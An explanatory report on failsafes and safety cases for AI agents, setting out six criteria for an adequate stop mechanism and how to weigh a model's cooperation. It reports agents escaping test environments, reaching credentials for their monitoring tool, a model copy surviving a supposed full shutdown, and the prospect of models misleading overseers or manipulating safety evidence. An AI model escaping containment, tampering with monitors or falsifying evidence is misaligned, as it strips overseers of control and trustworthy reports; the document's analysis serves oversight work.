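Published incident reports let readers check a safety case against what happened. OpenAI's employees can now propose incidents for disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Outsiders have reason to want more than this internal process. On November 18, the day OpenAI described these arrangements, California's attorney general said the state had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, as EconoTimes also reported. A developer could make its reports more useful by stating which claim in the safety case each incident disproved. If an incident contradicts none of the claims, the safety case left something out.

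### Criteria that most of the sources share

Engineers, lawyers and AI companies approach the problem differently but ask for much the same things. Bengio and colleagues include interruptibility, runtime assurance and validated deployment among ten principles for managing agents, and add that some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) asks for answers that an outsider can check: a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. For a failsafe, these demands amount to six criteria.

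| Criterion | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the system | A test in which the agent, with all its permissions, tries and fails to change the trigger, the monitor and the stop | One login that reaches both the agent's tools and the monitor |
| Speed that matches the harm | The measured time from the first dangerous action to a confirmed stop | A clock that starts only when somebody gives the order |
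| A tested safe state | Drills at several points in a task, including the worst one | Work left half done that nobody can finish or reverse |
| Coverage of internal use | A current list of where every copy runs, with monitoring on each | A copy that turns up later |
| Named authority | A person on duty at every hour who has used the stop in a drill | An alert that two teams each leave to the other |
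| Retesting after change | A record of the model, instructions, memory and permissions that the test covered | Any later change to one of them that nobody has assessed |

OpenAI's test in July failed on at least three of these. The agents could reach credentials for the monitoring tool, and they were not stopped until hours after the alert. Coverage of internal use failed in two ways: nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and another copy of the model turned up days after the company thought it had shut them all down. A developer could have checked each point beforehand without a theory of how the model thinks.

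The six criteria are necessary, but a failsafe can meet them all and still have a trigger that misses the danger. The integrity levels and recall figures discussed earlier help assess the trigger, but there is no agreement on when it is adequate.

### Can anyone give a number?

Functional safety engineers expect a developer to show with a figure that a failsafe is adequate. But Google says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its own assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests and safeguards will be needed at future levels of capability, because it found such lists too rigid.

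There is less disagreement about measuring the parts of a failsafe than about measuring the whole system. A developer can measure how long it takes to stop the system, how often a spending limit holds and what share of a fixed set of attacks a monitor catches, and it has little excuse for not publishing those figures. It can't honestly put a probability on a catastrophe that would arise in a way nobody has thought of, so a single figure for the whole system would mostly reflect guesses.

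### May the model's cooperation count?

Google accepts that a model at its lower level for misalignment may need fewer safeguards if it is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Anthropic also gives weight to evidence that a model does not tend to deceive or sabotage. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the learned component as little as possible, and Perez wants separate software to stop the system.

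Both sides can be right if they distinguish two quantities in the formula *N* × *p* × *L*. Good behaviour reduces *N*, the number of dangerous situations, while the failsafe determines *p*, the chance that a dangerous situation goes unstopped. Suppose a well-behaved agent causes one dangerous situation a year instead of ten, and its failsafe works nine times in ten without the agent's help. The company can expect one unstopped situation in ten years. If the failsafe instead works only when the agent obeys a request, *p* may be close to 1 in situations where the agent has stopped cooperating, and the company could expect nearly one a year. A developer may therefore expect fewer dangerous situations from a well-behaved agent, but should calculate *p* as if the agent will not help.

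### Systems more capable than their overseers

Nobody has shown that a failsafe would hold against a system that understands the failsafe better than its designers do. The most hopeful argument is that some failsafes work without outwitting the system. For example, no model can run in a data centre without power. But cutting the power works only if every copy of the model is in that data centre, and the people in charge find out about the problem in time and are willing to act. A system that can escape unnoticed or mislead those people can defeat this failsafe. OpenAI does not claim that its test environments are impossible to breach.

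The evidence may also become less trustworthy as models improve. Anthropic warns that once models can automate research, they may do much of the work behind the company's risk assessments, which should then consider whether the models have manipulated key evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers already use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. A safety case fails the first of the six criteria if its evidence comes mainly from the system it concerns.

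McKee suggests that developers publish how long they take to build a model and how long they take to check it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. If an outside reviewer had received the evidence on GPT-6 Astra at its launch and taken the 30 days that Anthropic allows, they would have finished about when GPT-6.1 Astra was due.
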